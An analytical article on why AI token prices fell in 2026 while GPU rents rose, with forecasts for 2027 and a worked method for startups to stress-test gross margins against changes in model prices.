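Musk's other posts are some evidence that capacity available today is still scarce. He offered to rent GB300 chips from other companies, but only chips that already had power. They would run Grok, SpaceX's AI model, and free SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center for training. For a startup that buys tokens, the small-cluster rate is more relevant. SemiAnalysis says large mixture-of-experts models run best on systems such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 chips, and a host can fit many of these systems into a cluster of fewer than 5,000 chips.

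### Did demand or credit cause the autumn highs?

The simplest explanation of the highs is that companies wanted more computing power than existed. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues that each new model can do so many more useful tasks that demand will always exceed supply. Open-weight models add to the demand for older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one, which gives companies a reason to keep renting hardware that accountants had expected to be nearly worthless. The strongest evidence that demand exceeded supply is how much expensive short-term capacity Anthropic bought in the third quarter.

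The other explanation is that lenders withdrew. A young company that can't borrow to buy servers has to rent them, so a credit squeeze adds renters while stopping neoclouds from building. SemiAnalysis explains in an article on GPU loans that lenders usually finance a cluster only if its tenant has a strong credit rating or a hyperscaler guarantees the rent. If the hyperscalers reach the limit of what they can guarantee, lending on these terms stops.

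Higher interest rates alone can't explain the 48% rise in B200 rents since August. If a neocloud repays a five-year loan in equal yearly installments, each installment is 22% higher at 15% interest than at 7%, and 25% higher at 16%. Loan payments are only part of what rent has to cover, so passing on the whole increase would raise rents by a smaller percentage. A refusal to lend could explain the rise, because less capacity would be built and renters would bid against each other for what exists.

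Prices are consistent with a shortage that was worse for buyers with less access to credit. SemiAnalysis found that for most of 2026 the big AI labs and hyperscalers, which could raise money easily, took almost all new chips on contracts of up to five years. Few chips were left for rentals of under three years, and the prices in those few deals were distorted. SpaceX's small customers were paying nearly 40% more per Blackwell chip than Anthropic and Google. That premium disappeared when new chips became available on shorter contracts.

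Some of the demand was also precautionary. In the spring, companies that had on-demand chips kept them even when prices rose, and some renters divided their clusters and sublet the parts. Companies afraid of being shut out would order more than they needed, and the extra servers are now coming back through brokers. Ara Kharazian of Ramp told Phillips that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending the fastest. The labs' demand for chips looks real, but the top rents of October and November overstated what a typical user needed or could afford.

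### What the customer notices

Some suppliers raised prices during the spring chip shortage. Zhipu raised its prices by 83%, although other developers were giving tokens away at the time. Customers can easily compare a published price rise with a competitor's offer, so suppliers that run out of chips often ration in less visible ways.

The most common of these is the usage limit, which caps how many requests or tokens a customer can send per minute. Suppose the cap is 500,000 input tokens a minute, not counting cache reads. The 60-call agent job uses 138,000 tokens of fresh input, so the startup can finish about 217 jobs an hour. If the supplier halves the cap, it can finish about 109. The price per job stays the same, but the startup has to turn customers away at busy hours or buy from a second supplier. Subscribers had the same problem in April with the changes to OpenClaw and Codex.

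Slower service is harder to notice than a price rise, because the bill stays the same. A supplier short of chips can put more customers on each one, which slows the text each customer receives. In 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, Patel argues that Claude Code's fast mode and OpenAI's priority queue turn this trade-off into a product. A startup that depends on quick replies would then pay the doubled fast-mode rate to get back a speed it once had at the ordinary price.

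When requests exceed capacity, some fail. Anthropic's API returns error 429 when a customer exceeds its own limit and error 529 when the whole service is overloaded. A startup that logs the two separately can tell whether to ask for a higher limit or send work elsewhere. Retrying after an overload error usually costs little in tokens but adds delay, and if an agent waits longer than its cache lasts, the startup pays the full input rate for the agent to re-read its history.

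Companies that rent chips also had to commit for longer. CoreWeave extended its minimum contract from one year to three, and some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. Smaller AI companies agreed to contracts of more than four years and paid over 20% in advance, which had been unusual for contracts that long. These terms affect API customers through the companies that host open-weight models. A host that commits for three years must either charge enough to cover the risk that rents fall or stop offering models with uncertain demand.

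The newest models can also be unavailable at any price. In April, Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access to its newest model, because of both security concerns and limited capacity. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company was making "very tough trades" about projects it could not pursue because it lacked computing power. A startup without access may have to compete against products built on a model it cannot buy.

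### Why token prices fell while rents rose

Suppliers offset part of the rise in rents by getting more tokens out of each chip. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs 3-fold a year, or 24% in three months. Combined with the 48% rise in B200 rents since late August, that would leave the cost per token about 12% higher. Patel estimates a much faster decline, based on his firm's ongoing tests of chips and software, which show the cost of serving at equal quality falling about 60-fold a year, or 64% in three months. With the same rise in rents, the cost per token would drop 47%, close to the 49% fall in Anthropic's token prices.

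Patel's figure describes the best setup on the newest hardware, which few suppliers match, and it includes gains from better models as well as better serving. Part of the fall in token prices came from agents reading more text from the cache. The contribution of efficiency probably lies between the two estimates, so it offset much of the rise in rents and perhaps all of it.

Long contracts delay the effect of the rise in chip rents. If a supplier pays $3 an hour under old contracts for 80% of its chips and rents the rest at the market rate, an increase in that rate from $4 to $9 raises its average rent from $3.20 to $4.20, or 31% instead of 125%. Doubling the number of tokens each chip produces in the same period would still cut the supplier's cost per token by about a third. Anthropic has less of this protection, because short-term capacity made up about half of its computing bill in the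 third quarter.

Rents for Nvidia chips affect some suppliers less directly. Google DeepMind serves its models on Google's own chips, called TPUs, and Patel says Anthropic does nearly all the early training of its models on them. He adds that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are designed around Nvidia chips and run poorly on TPUs, so their hosts can't easily avoid a rise in those rents by switching to TPUs.

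Suppliers absorbed the rest. In the third quarter, Anthropic's margin over its computing costs shrank and OpenAI's adjusted loss grew. Anthropic's revenue still exceeded its total spending on computing, so it is an exception to Phillips's conclusion, based on the diverging prices, that the industry is selling below cost and that the gap is widening.

Higher chip rents may still reach API customers. Contract rents tend to follow spot rents by about 90 days, so part of the autumn peak could appear in contracts signed early in 2027. If a quarter of the imaginary supplier's old contracts expire and it renews them at $9 an hour, its average rent rises from $4.20 to $5.40, or 29%. It would then need 29% more tokens per chip to keep its cost per token the same. If the market rent were $5, the average would be $3.80, lower than before the renewals, so the November falls matter even to a company that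 has never rented a chip. Hosts on short leases, and the startups that buy open-weight models from them, will be affected first by a change in either direction.

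## Judging whether prices will keep falling

Chip rents in new contracts could rise early in 2027 while token prices keep falling, just as the two diverged in the autumn of 2026. In that case, the forecast "prices will keep falling" would be too vague to be right or wrong. A checkable forecast includes the measure, the class of models, the date, the amount and where the result will be published. "In November 2027, businesses on Ramp will pay OpenAI and Anthropic less than $0.45 per million tokens on average" meets that standard, because an average of $0.60 would prove it wrong.

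Whether AI prices keep falling can depend on whether we measure what suppliers pay to run models or what customers pay to use them. On March 25, 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner published forecasts of both. Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030 suppliers would pay over 90% less than in 2025 to run a model with a trillion parameters. Its analysts Scheibmeir and Swan (2026) wrote in *Analyst Take* that the cost of using advanced AI was at an all-time low and that "this will not last." Both forecasts could come true, since suppliers may keep the savings. The trade news site Channel Dive reports that Gartner doesn't expect businesses to benefit directly, partly because agents use more tokens per task.

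### Four forecasts for November 2027

These forecasts extend the price record up to late 2026, and the ranges are rough.

| Measure | Late 2026 | November 2027 | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at fixed ability, for a score the best models first reached in late 2026 | Set at 100 | 20 or less | Epoch AI's benchmark costs |
| Effective price that businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, per million tokens | $0.50–$0.63 | $0.33–$0.42, though $0.25–$0.65 is plausible | Ramp's monthly index |
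| List price of the best model on sale, per million tokens | $10 input, $50 output | $5–$20 input, $25–$100 output | Suppliers' price pages |
| A startup's total bill, before any growth in customers | Set at 100 | 100–200 | Its own invoices |

The forecast of a fivefold fall in the price of a fixed level of ability is the safest, because the average yearly fall is 13-fold and prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score.

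By Tunguz's reading of the Ramp data, the effective price in mid-November 2026 was 46% of its January 2025 level, an average fall of 34% a year. Another year at that rate would bring it to between $0.33 and $0.42. But in late February 2026 the price was roughly where it had been 13 months earlier, and nearly all of the decline came in the following nine months.

The price of the best model has not trended downward. Appenzeller (2024) pointed out in *Welcome to LLMflation* that OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch three years earlier. GPT-6 Astra costs $50. According to Tunguz, the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Tunguz also calculated in August that the most expensive group of models cost 13 times as much as the cheapest group for about a fifth more measured intelligence. Suppliers have little reason to lower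 that premium as long as some buyers pay it.

A startup's total bill depends on how many tokens it uses as well as on their price. If the effective price falls by a third and its product uses twice as many tokens, the bill rises by a third. In August 2026, Gartner predicted that the cost of running models for each agentic workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028, roughly doubling each year, even with model prices falling. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber spent its whole annual AI budget in four months as its staff used Claude Code more, then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. The low end of the range comes from Ramp's customers, who used more tokens in August and September but spent about the same.

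### The case for further falls

The best argument that prices will keep falling is that models keep getting cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring a gain of a little over threefold a year. The main objection is that suppliers can't repeat some of these gains. Appenzeller credited the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers with at least a fourfold improvement, and there is little room below four bits, so he thought the yearly fall in prices might slow. Epoch's November figures suggest that it hasn't slowed much yet, since capacity to run agents still grew nearly twice as fast as raw computing power.

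Efficiency lowers prices only if competition forces suppliers to pass the savings on. Competition can also lower prices without efficiency gains, but *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that those declines stop once prices reach the competitive level. In May 2026, Epoch AI guessed in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that OpenAI sold its GPT models at a gross margin of about 50%. If so, OpenAI could halve its prices and still cover the cost of serving. It has since cut the input rate on its Sol models by 60%, so unless the guess was too low, any further large cut requires cheaper serving.

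Open-weight rivals keep pushing prices down, though the cheapest may have little left to cut. An industry insider told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of electricity. DeepSeek's own 2025 figures put chip rent several times below its list prices, so the insider may have been exaggerating, but the remark fits the 75% cut DeepSeek had just made. Open models have also stopped catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI found in June that they were four months behind, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

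Buyers can switch suppliers easily, and some companies now steer employees to cheaper models by default. The number of serious suppliers is also growing. Kharazian reports that 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid SpaceX's AI division in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, and he expects a three-way race to push prices down further. But many buyers don't switch. According to Roytburg, Anthropic's effective price had not fallen below about $0.90 since June, while OpenAI's kept falling. Kharazian told her that Anthropic's edge "is wearing down", but its customers stayed for months despite the higher price.

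New chips should help. JPMorgan estimates that there will be 43% more AI chips in 2027 than in 2026, and Epoch AI found that the computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom, which helps Google make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But in May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. For capacity to keep up with demand, the computing needed for each token's worth of work would have to fall by about two-thirds every year. The algorithmic gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured would be just about enough to do that.

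The recent fall in chip rents is the weakest evidence that AI prices will keep falling. If the autumn rise in rents didn't stop the price war, November's modest fall is a poor reason to expect new cuts.

### The case for a reversal

Pessimists most often point to supplier losses. Josh Bersin's *AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up* (2026) calculates that data center investors need at least $1 trillion a year in revenue to earn a 15% return, and concludes that businesses will have to pay twice as much for software. Tangermann quotes an estimate by Will Sommer of Gartner that AI companies need close to $2 trillion a year by 2029. Gartner also calculated that with a 10% profit on each token, token use would have to grow 50,000- to 100,000-fold by 2030. That is 15- to 18-fold a year for four years, well above Epoch's estimate of 10-fold.

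These sums reflect how much investors hope to earn, but no supplier can charge enough to earn it while a rival sells a similar model for less. An existing data center costs little to keep running, so disappointed investors may have to accept losses. Bersin himself thinks the high valuations will probably collapse at some point. The need for cash did not raise prices in 2026 either. Tunguz argued in the first half of the year that suppliers cut prices when cash is plentiful and raise them when it is tight, and that record spending on data centers had made cash tight at all three big suppliers. Spending stayed high, but by the end of September OpenAI and Anthropic had made their deepest price cuts of the year while preparing to sell shares.

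Costlier borrowing is a more plausible cause of higher prices, but it would act slowly. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds that paid for neocloud data centers are vulnerable if token prices stay low. If a neocloud failed, whoever bought its chips cheaply could rent them out for less. The harm would come later, when lenders refused to finance the next round of data centers, so a credit squeeze in 2027 would be more likely to raise prices in 2028 than in 2027.

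The number of suppliers could also fall, though so far it has grown. The newest, SpaceX, sells models that compete with Anthropic's and Google's, and it also rents chips to both companies on contracts that either side can eventually end with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX decided to keep its chips for its own models, Anthropic would have to replace a large amount of computing power quickly.

US chip controls could lower AI prices at first but raise them later. Parekh notes that the new limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad may free up capacity for American labs in the short term. Over a longer period, they could slow the Chinese developers whose open-weight models hold down everyone else's prices. China's own chips may not fill the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's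 largest. If open models fell eight months behind closed ones instead of four, closed suppliers could charge a premium for each new ability for twice as long. Models already published would stay available, so the startups affected would be those that need something better than today's open models.

Finally, the leading developers could keep their strongest models for themselves. Anthropic came close to this in April, when it restricted a release to about 40 organizations. A developer might do this for safety reasons, or because it could earn more by using scarce chips for its own research and products than by selling tokens. It could also sell only the work its models complete. Sarah Friar of OpenAI said in September that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens.

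If a model is never sold through an API, it has no price, so a price index would not reflect its absence. Startups might have to compete with products built on a model they can't buy, and the models they can buy might stop getting cheaper. Zhu found that models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper a year, so nearly all of the fall came from new releases. Developers could still train small models on the output of the private ones and sell those, which would keep prices falling for ordinary work. Competition also discourages developers from keeping their best models private, because a rival that sells its best model can take their customers.

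### How earlier forecasts turned out

Between March and May 2026, several writers declared the end of cheap AI, shortly before prices began their steepest fall in years. An earlier forecast had overestimated how far prices would fall.

| Forecast | Published | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | November 2024 | A 10-fold yearly fall at equal performance was the trend, though it might slow | Zhu found no measurable fall in token prices at equal capability from January to July 2026 |
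| Axios | March 2026 | AI might never be as cheap to use again | Ramp's effective price fell 48% from its February peak by October, but total spending reached a new high |
| Scheibmeir and Swan | March 2026 | The all-time low in cost would not last | Same fall in the effective price |
| Tangermann | April 2026 | Business customers could soon pay more | Same fall in the effective price |
| Josh Bersin | May 2026 | Prices would "skyrocket" | Silicon Data's index peaked that month and fell 54% by October |
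| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Token prices for large models would rise | Chip rents rose and GPT-6 Astra cost more than GPT-5.5 (twice as much for input, two-thirds more for output), but most large models got cheaper |

Appenzeller tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a set score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The price for a low score fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens in three years, or 10-fold a year, and the price for a higher score fell 62-fold in about 20 months. He wrote that the future rate was "very hard to predict", but many people who repeated the 10-fold figure left this out. At that rate, prices would have fallen about 68% in the first half of 2026, but Zhu could detect no fall in that period. Over a longer period the trend recovered, and Epoch's average rate of decline to 2026 is faster than Appenzeller's.

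Others had confused the price per token with the total bill. OODA Loop's *Cutting-Edge AI Was Supposed to Get Cheaper. It’s More Expensive Than Ever* describes developers whose costs rose because newer models did more reasoning, although many experts had expected costs to fall a few months earlier.

The spring pessimists mostly treated price rises on a few new models and a real chip shortage as the start of a general trend. Epoch AI was more careful. Its capacity estimate held model size fixed, but it warned that efficiency gains could let smaller models quickly match the best ones, and they did. Tunguz was also nearly right when he wrote on March 30 that the next generation of top models might cost more. He limited his forecast to those models, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did cost more, while most other models became cheaper.

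The price of a fixed level of ability has kept falling over periods of a year or more, but it can stall for six months, so forecasts of a further fall seem more reliable over the longer period. The effective price changed direction within weeks of some forecasts and within a few months of the rest. A startup that sets its customers' prices a year ahead should therefore treat the direction of the effective price as unknown, even if the latest month shows a clear trend.

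### Computer memory as a comparison

Memory chips are a useful guide because their price has fallen for decades, with frequent temporary jumps. A megabyte cost several thousand dollars in 1980 and about a third of a cent in 2020, an average fall of roughly 30% a year.

According to the research firm TrendForce, the contract price of a common PC memory chip, the 8-gigabit DDR4, averaged $8.19 in September 2018, $1.30 in September 2023 and $9.30 in December 2025, which was higher than in 2018. A buyer who had extended the 30% annual decline from 2018 would have expected about $1.38 in 2023, close to the actual price. For December 2025, the same method gives about $0.62, and the actual price was 15 times as high.

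Three companies make most of the world's memory. They cut production when prices collapse, and because new factories take years to build, they can't expand quickly when demand returns. Part of the 2025 price jump was specific to an aging type of memory, since makers were moving their factories to newer types, including the kind that AI chips use. A startup that depends on an old AI model faces a similar risk if its supplier retires the model.

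Unlike memory makers, model suppliers can use better software to produce more tokens from the same chips within months. A buyer can also change models far more easily than a computer maker can replace memory. Those differences should make spikes in token prices shorter and smaller than spikes in memory prices. Spikes can still happen, as when Silicon Data's index roughly doubled in about six months before losing the whole gain. Serving models also requires memory, so another jump in memory prices would raise the cost of new AI servers.

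### Scenarios for 2027

| Scenario | What startups would pay | Early signs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price war spreads to the top models | Less for every class of model | A new flagship launches below $10 for input; SpaceX keeps gaining customers | Suppliers' price pages; Kharazian's monthly update |
| The market splits | Less for ordinary work, the same or more for the best model | Small and mid-sized models get cheaper while flagship prices hold; the top models' share of spending rises from October's 69.5% | Suppliers' price pages; Kharazian's monthly update |
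| Costs catch up | More for most models, starting with open-weight ones | B200 rents pass $10 an hour again; hosts raise prices; Anthropic's revenue falls below 1.72 times its computing costs | Ornn's index; hosts' price pages; Anthropic's quarterly reports |
| The best models go off sale | Little change for existing models, no access to new ones | Developers announce models without an API price or only for chosen customers; open models fall further behind | Launch announcements; Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models |

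A split market is the most likely of the four outcomes because it only requires the market to stay as it was in the second half of 2026. In September, OpenAI charged $10 for input to GPT-6 Astra and $2 for GPT-6 Sol, and customers bought both. A wider price war is the next most likely. It would take one big supplier choosing to give up margin to gain market share for top models, and SpaceX has the computing power to try.

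Costs would catch up only if rents rose again and efficiency gains slowed. Hosts on short leases would raise their prices first, so open-weight prices are a better early warning than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A one-month rise in Ramp's average would be weak evidence, because a popular new flagship can cause it. A rise lasting two or three months while the top models' share of spending held steady would be stronger evidence. Nobody outside the companies can usefully estimate the odds that they will stop selling their best models, because a few executives would make that decision.

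Some price rises are scheduled in advance. Google's newer Flash models will double in price on January 1, 2027, and Google will start charging for cache writes on two Gemini 4 models on January 12. A startup can budget for both now. It can also tell about a quarter ahead when higher rents are likely to reach the contracts its model host signs. A scheduled rise can still be cancelled, as happened when Anthropic made Sonnet 5's launch price permanent.

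Startups usually can't tell in advance when a supplier will change its strategy. Most of OpenClaw's users could not have known in March that Anthropic would stop covering their use under its flat-fee plans in April, and OpenAI's June price list gave no sign of the 80% cut to Luna's price in July. A startup can calculate what its next bill would be after either kind of change, and that figure is more useful than an estimate of how likely the change is.

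## Working out how exposed a startup is

A founder can estimate the effect of a price change from five numbers, most of which are already in the company's accounts. Suppose a startup sells an AI assistant to 1,000 business customers for $200 a month each, which brings in $200,000 a month. Serving those customers costs $60,000 a month in model fees and another $20,000 for hosting, payment processing and support. Salaries, rent and other fixed costs come to $320,000 a month, and the company has $3 million in the bank.

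### Five figures to collect

| Measure | How to find it | This startup |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees as a share of revenue (*m*) | Suppliers' invoices for customers' use, divided by revenue | 30% |
| Gross margin (*G*) | Revenue minus model fees and other service costs, divided by revenue | 60% |
| Spending with no tested substitute | Fees for models that no other model has matched on the startup's own work, divided by all model fees | 40% |
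| Time locked into fixed prices | Average time before the startup can change what a customer pays | 6 months |
| Concentration of use | Share of model fees that comes from the heaviest 5% of customers | 50% |

A startup's model fees and gross margin determine how large a price rise it can absorb. It is exposed to a single supplier's price rises wherever it has no tested substitute, because it can't move that spending elsewhere.

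*m* is easy to understate. The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* reports that some startups record part of their model spending as marketing, which makes their gross margins look better. If the example startup did this with $20,000 of model fees for free trials, it would report a gross margin of 70% and model fees of 20% of revenue, but it would still owe its suppliers $60,000.

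Spending on AI tools that employees use in their work usually belongs in fixed costs. Riehl (2026), in *Ballooning AI costs have Canadian startups weighing alternatives*, reports that the head of the software company Fellow said on a June panel of Ottawa founders that his company paid Anthropic seven figures a year. Half of his team also used the coding tool Cursor, on which a single developer could easily spend $2,000 a month. A rise in these costs uses up cash but doesn't reduce gross margin.

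### The stress test

Suppose model prices are *k* times what they were, while customers use the product as much as before and pay the same for it. Model fees go from *m* to *k* × *m* as a share of revenue, an increase of *m*(*k* − 1). Nothing else changes, so the whole increase comes out of the margin:

New gross margin = *G* − *m*(*k* − 1)

The margin reaches zero when *m*(*k* − 1) = *G*, or *k* = 1 + *G*/*m*. For the example startup, that is 1 + 0.60/0.30 = 3, a threefold rise.

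| Model prices | Monthly model fees | Gross margin | Monthly loss | Cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved (*k* = 0.5) | $30,000 | 75% | $170,000 | 17.6 months |
| Unchanged (*k* = 1) | $60,000 | 60% | $200,000 | 15 months |
| Up by half (*k* = 1.5) | $90,000 | 45% | $230,000 | 13 months |
| Doubled (*k* = 2) | $120,000 | 30% | $260,000 | 11.5 months |
| Tripled (*k* = 3) | $180,000 | 0% | $320,000 | 9.4 months |

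Doubling the API price halves the startup's margin but cuts the time until it runs out of money by less than a quarter, because most of its spending is on salaries and other fixed costs. At three times the original price, customers' payments only cover the cost of serving them. Above that, each new customer adds to the loss.

If $20,000 of the fixed costs were for ten developers' coding tools, and the price of those tools doubled too, the monthly loss would be $280,000 and the cash would last 10.7 months. Anything that lowers *m*, such as moving work to a cheaper model, raises the price at which the margin falls to zero.

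The startup should run the test again for a price rise at one supplier. If only the models with no tested substitute double in price, fees go up by $24,000 and the margin falls to 48%, assuming the other suppliers hold their prices.

The multiplier *k* can also come from using more tokens. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), based on the investment firm's survey, describes a company that budgeted ten cents a run for an automated workflow. The cost passed $1.50 as the agents retried and corrected their own work, a rise of more than 15-fold with no change in the price of a token. If a workflow that made up a tenth of the example startup's fees became 15 times as expensive, its cost would go from $6,000 to $90,000 a month and the company's gross margin would drop from 60% to 18%.

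An investor who knows only a company's gross margin can still work out a minimum for the break-even multiple. Model fees can't exceed the cost of service, so *m* is at most 1 − *G*, and the break-even multiple is at least 1/(1 − *G*). Model prices would have to rise at least 2.5-fold to erase a 60% margin, and at least 1.5-fold to erase a 35% margin. This minimum is too high if the company has recorded some of its model fees as marketing.

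### Heavy users

An average can hide customers who cost more than they pay. In the example, the heaviest 5% are 50 customers who together pay $10,000 a month but account for half of the model fees, or $30,000, plus $1,000 of other service costs. The startup therefore loses $21,000 a month on them. The other 950 customers bring in $190,000 and cost $49,000 to serve, a margin of 74%.

If model prices double, the loss on the heavy users grows to $51,000 a month. Even if prices don't change, signing up 50 more heavy users would raise the startup's revenue by 5% but cut its gross margin from 60% to 47%.

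Dotan (2025) reported in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* that Cursor's overall gross margin was negative and changed from week to week. The biggest losses came from a group of individual developers who used their flat-fee subscriptions very heavily. Cursor earned far better margins on large companies, which paid partly by usage.

### Why price swings hurt

A startup can suffer from price swings even if prices end the year where they began. Silicon Data's index doubled by late May 2026 and then fell 54% by October. Few real bills followed the index closely, but if the example startup's fees had roughly done so, they would have risen from $60,000 a month to $120,000 and then fallen to about $55,000. Its gross margin would have dropped from 60% to 30% and then recovered to 62%.

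The startup's cash would have held up reasonably well. If the fees had risen steadily over the five months to May, the extra cost would have been about $150,000, less than one month of its normal losses. But the company would have set its hiring plan for the year in December, before the bills went up. Such surprises are common. In the ICONIQ survey, 92% of companies said the true cost of the AI they use internally was hard to predict, and token spending was the top source of budget overruns, according to the software-business site SaaStr (2026).

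Raising money at the wrong moment could cost far more than the extra fees. Investors watch gross margin closely and often judge it on the latest quarter. Suppose an investor values the example startup at ten times its annual gross profit. With the same product and customers, the company would be worth $7.2 million at May's margin and about $15 million at October's. A startup with 15 months of cash can wait for a better quarter, but one with four months usually can't.

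Fixed-price contracts delay the startup's price increases. If its customers are on annual contracts signed evenly through the year, about a twelfth come up for renewal each month. Suppose model prices double and the startup raises each customer's price at renewal by enough to cover the extra cost. It would still pay about half of the first year's increase, or $360,000, which is 12% of its cash. With monthly contracts, it would pay about $60,000. Fixed prices also let a startup keep the savings for a while when model prices fall, but that doesn't help if it has already run out of cash.

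### How a price fall can hurt

When model prices fall, competitors' costs fall too, and customers start asking for discounts. If model prices halve, the example startup saves $30,000 a month, but a 15% cut in its own prices would cancel that saving. In general, a startup loses the whole benefit if it has to cut its own prices by *m*(1 − *k*), which here is 30% × 0.5 = 15%.

Its reported gross margin would still improve. After both changes, revenue is $170,000 and service costs are $50,000, so the margin rises from 60% to 71%. But the startup still earns $120,000 in gross profit and loses $200,000 a month. An investor who looked only at the margin would think the company was in better shape.

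A fall in AI prices hurts a startup more if it has committed to spending in advance. Suppose it has promised a supplier $60,000 a month for a year, perhaps in return for a discount. If prices halve, it keeps paying $60,000 for work that costs a new competitor $30,000. If it matches the competitor's 15% price cut, its gross margin drops to 53% and its cash lasts 13 months, the same as after a 50% price rise. If the commitment is in dollars, it buys twice as many tokens at the new price, but that helps only if the startup can use them.

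The panel in Ottawa took place seven weeks before OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Vanessa Galarneau, chief financial officer of the startup Pluvo, told the audience that prices were "going to increase again" because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Riehl's article also mentioned a report that OpenAI was considering drastic cuts. A startup that had acted on Galarneau's forecast by locking in June's rates for a year would have overpaid for most of that year. Two of the other founders had instead moved between models to take advantage of promotions or credits.

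### Resellers and companies for which the model is a small input

Startups that mostly resell a model's output have much less room to absorb higher AI prices than companies that add a model to a product people already pay for. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Business | *m* | *G* | Margin if model prices double | Rise that removes the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that writes code to order | 70% | 20% | −50% | 1.3-fold |
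| AI assistant from the example | 30% | 60% | 30% | 3-fold |
| Payroll software with an AI help feature | 3% | 80% | 77% | About 28-fold |

One way to tell which group a company belongs to is to ask what customers would still pay for if the model stopped working. The payroll company would still run the payroll, while the maker of the code-writing tool would have little to sell. CloudZero quotes a less exposed company's disclosure that gross margin on its creative subscriptions "was stable as AI costs remained minimal."

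A company can move from one group to the other. If the cost of running the payroll company's AI feature rose fivefold, as Gartner expects for agentic workflows through 2028, its margin would fall from 80% to 68%. Companies in the ICONIQ survey that didn't start out selling AI expect AI products to grow from 32% of their revenue in 2025 to 53% in 2027. They should recalculate *m* at least every time they add an AI feature.

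### What AI companies report about their margins

In the second quarter of 2026, when token prices were near their peak, ICONIQ surveyed about 305 executives at software companies that build AI products. The average gross margin on those products was 45% in 2025, well below that of ordinary software. The executives expected 53% in 2026 and 59% in 2027, and two-thirds said they were making more on each query than before. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook*, quoted by CloudZero, gives gross margins of 50–60% for AI companies and 80–90% for subscription software.

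By the minimum formula, a 45% margin can absorb at least a 1.8-fold rise in model prices, and a 53% margin at least a 2.1-fold rise. If the executives' projections are right, the average company in the survey could have survived a doubling of model prices in 2026 with some margin left. But the executives are reporting on their own companies, and the sample includes companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can negotiate discounts that a small startup can't.

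SaaStr reports that in a survey ICONIQ published in January 2026, companies that only built applications had average margins of 45%, compared with 53% for those that worked on both models and the product. As products grew, model costs rose from 20% to 23% of total spending, while the share spent on staff fell from 32% to 26%. A startup can therefore become more exposed to AI prices as it grows.

Figures for individual startups are much more extreme than the survey averages. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that model costs cut the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June. Its costs rose from about 50 cents to $1.50 for each dollar of revenue. Even if all of those costs were model fees, a doubling of token prices would only have cut the margin to zero, so Harvey's customers were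 probably also using more tokens for each dollar they paid. The margin turned positive again after the company built its own model on the open-weight Kimi K3.

Replit, whose software lets people build applications by describing them, had gross margins between −14% and 36% during 2025. The Information's *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents* reports that its annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, grew from $2 million in August 2024 to $144 million in July 2025 after it launched a coding agent. The cost of the models behind the agent also grew. Sacra's *Finance & ops at Replit on AI-powered development platforms* puts gross margins at 23% for Replit and 35% for Lovable, a competitor. At 23%, a 30% rise in model prices could eliminate the margin.

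In spring 2026, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company's gross margin had been positive for over a year, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Why Replit's Jordanian Founder Amjad Masad Is Choosing Independence Over A Buyout*. His claim fits The Information's figures only if the negative months came early in 2025. Masad said the margin had let Replit stay independent, and that Cursor's losses would make staying independent "incredibly hard."

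Cursor's margin has switched between positive and negative at least twice. Ding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, cites people close to the company who say it was slightly positive for at least the first year. It was negative by August 2025 and −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026. By April it was slightly positive again, which Sacra attributes to Cursor's own Composer model and to sending more work to cheaper models.

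At a gross margin of −23%, Cursor spent $1.23 to serve customers for every dollar they paid. Sacra estimates that Cursor's annualized revenue was $1.2 billion at the end of 2025, which would put the gross loss at about $23 million a month. To break even at the same revenue, Cursor had to cut the cost of serving customers by 19%.

The losses more likely came from customers on flat fees using more tokens as agents took on longer jobs than from higher list prices. Cursor relied heavily on Anthropic, which did not raise its Sonnet or Opus prices over that period. A startup that stress-tested only its suppliers' price lists would have missed the extra usage, so *k* should stand for the change in the cost of serving a customer.

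### Can a startup pass the rise on?

The stress test assumes that customers pay none of the increase. A common objection is that when every competitor buys from the same few suppliers, a price rise affects them all equally, so they can all charge more. The example startup would have to raise its own price by 30%, from $200 to $260 a month, to fully recover a doubling of model prices. If no customers left, it would still earn $120,000 in gross profit and its cash would last 15 months. Its gross margin would fall to 46%, because the same profit would be a smaller share of higher revenue.

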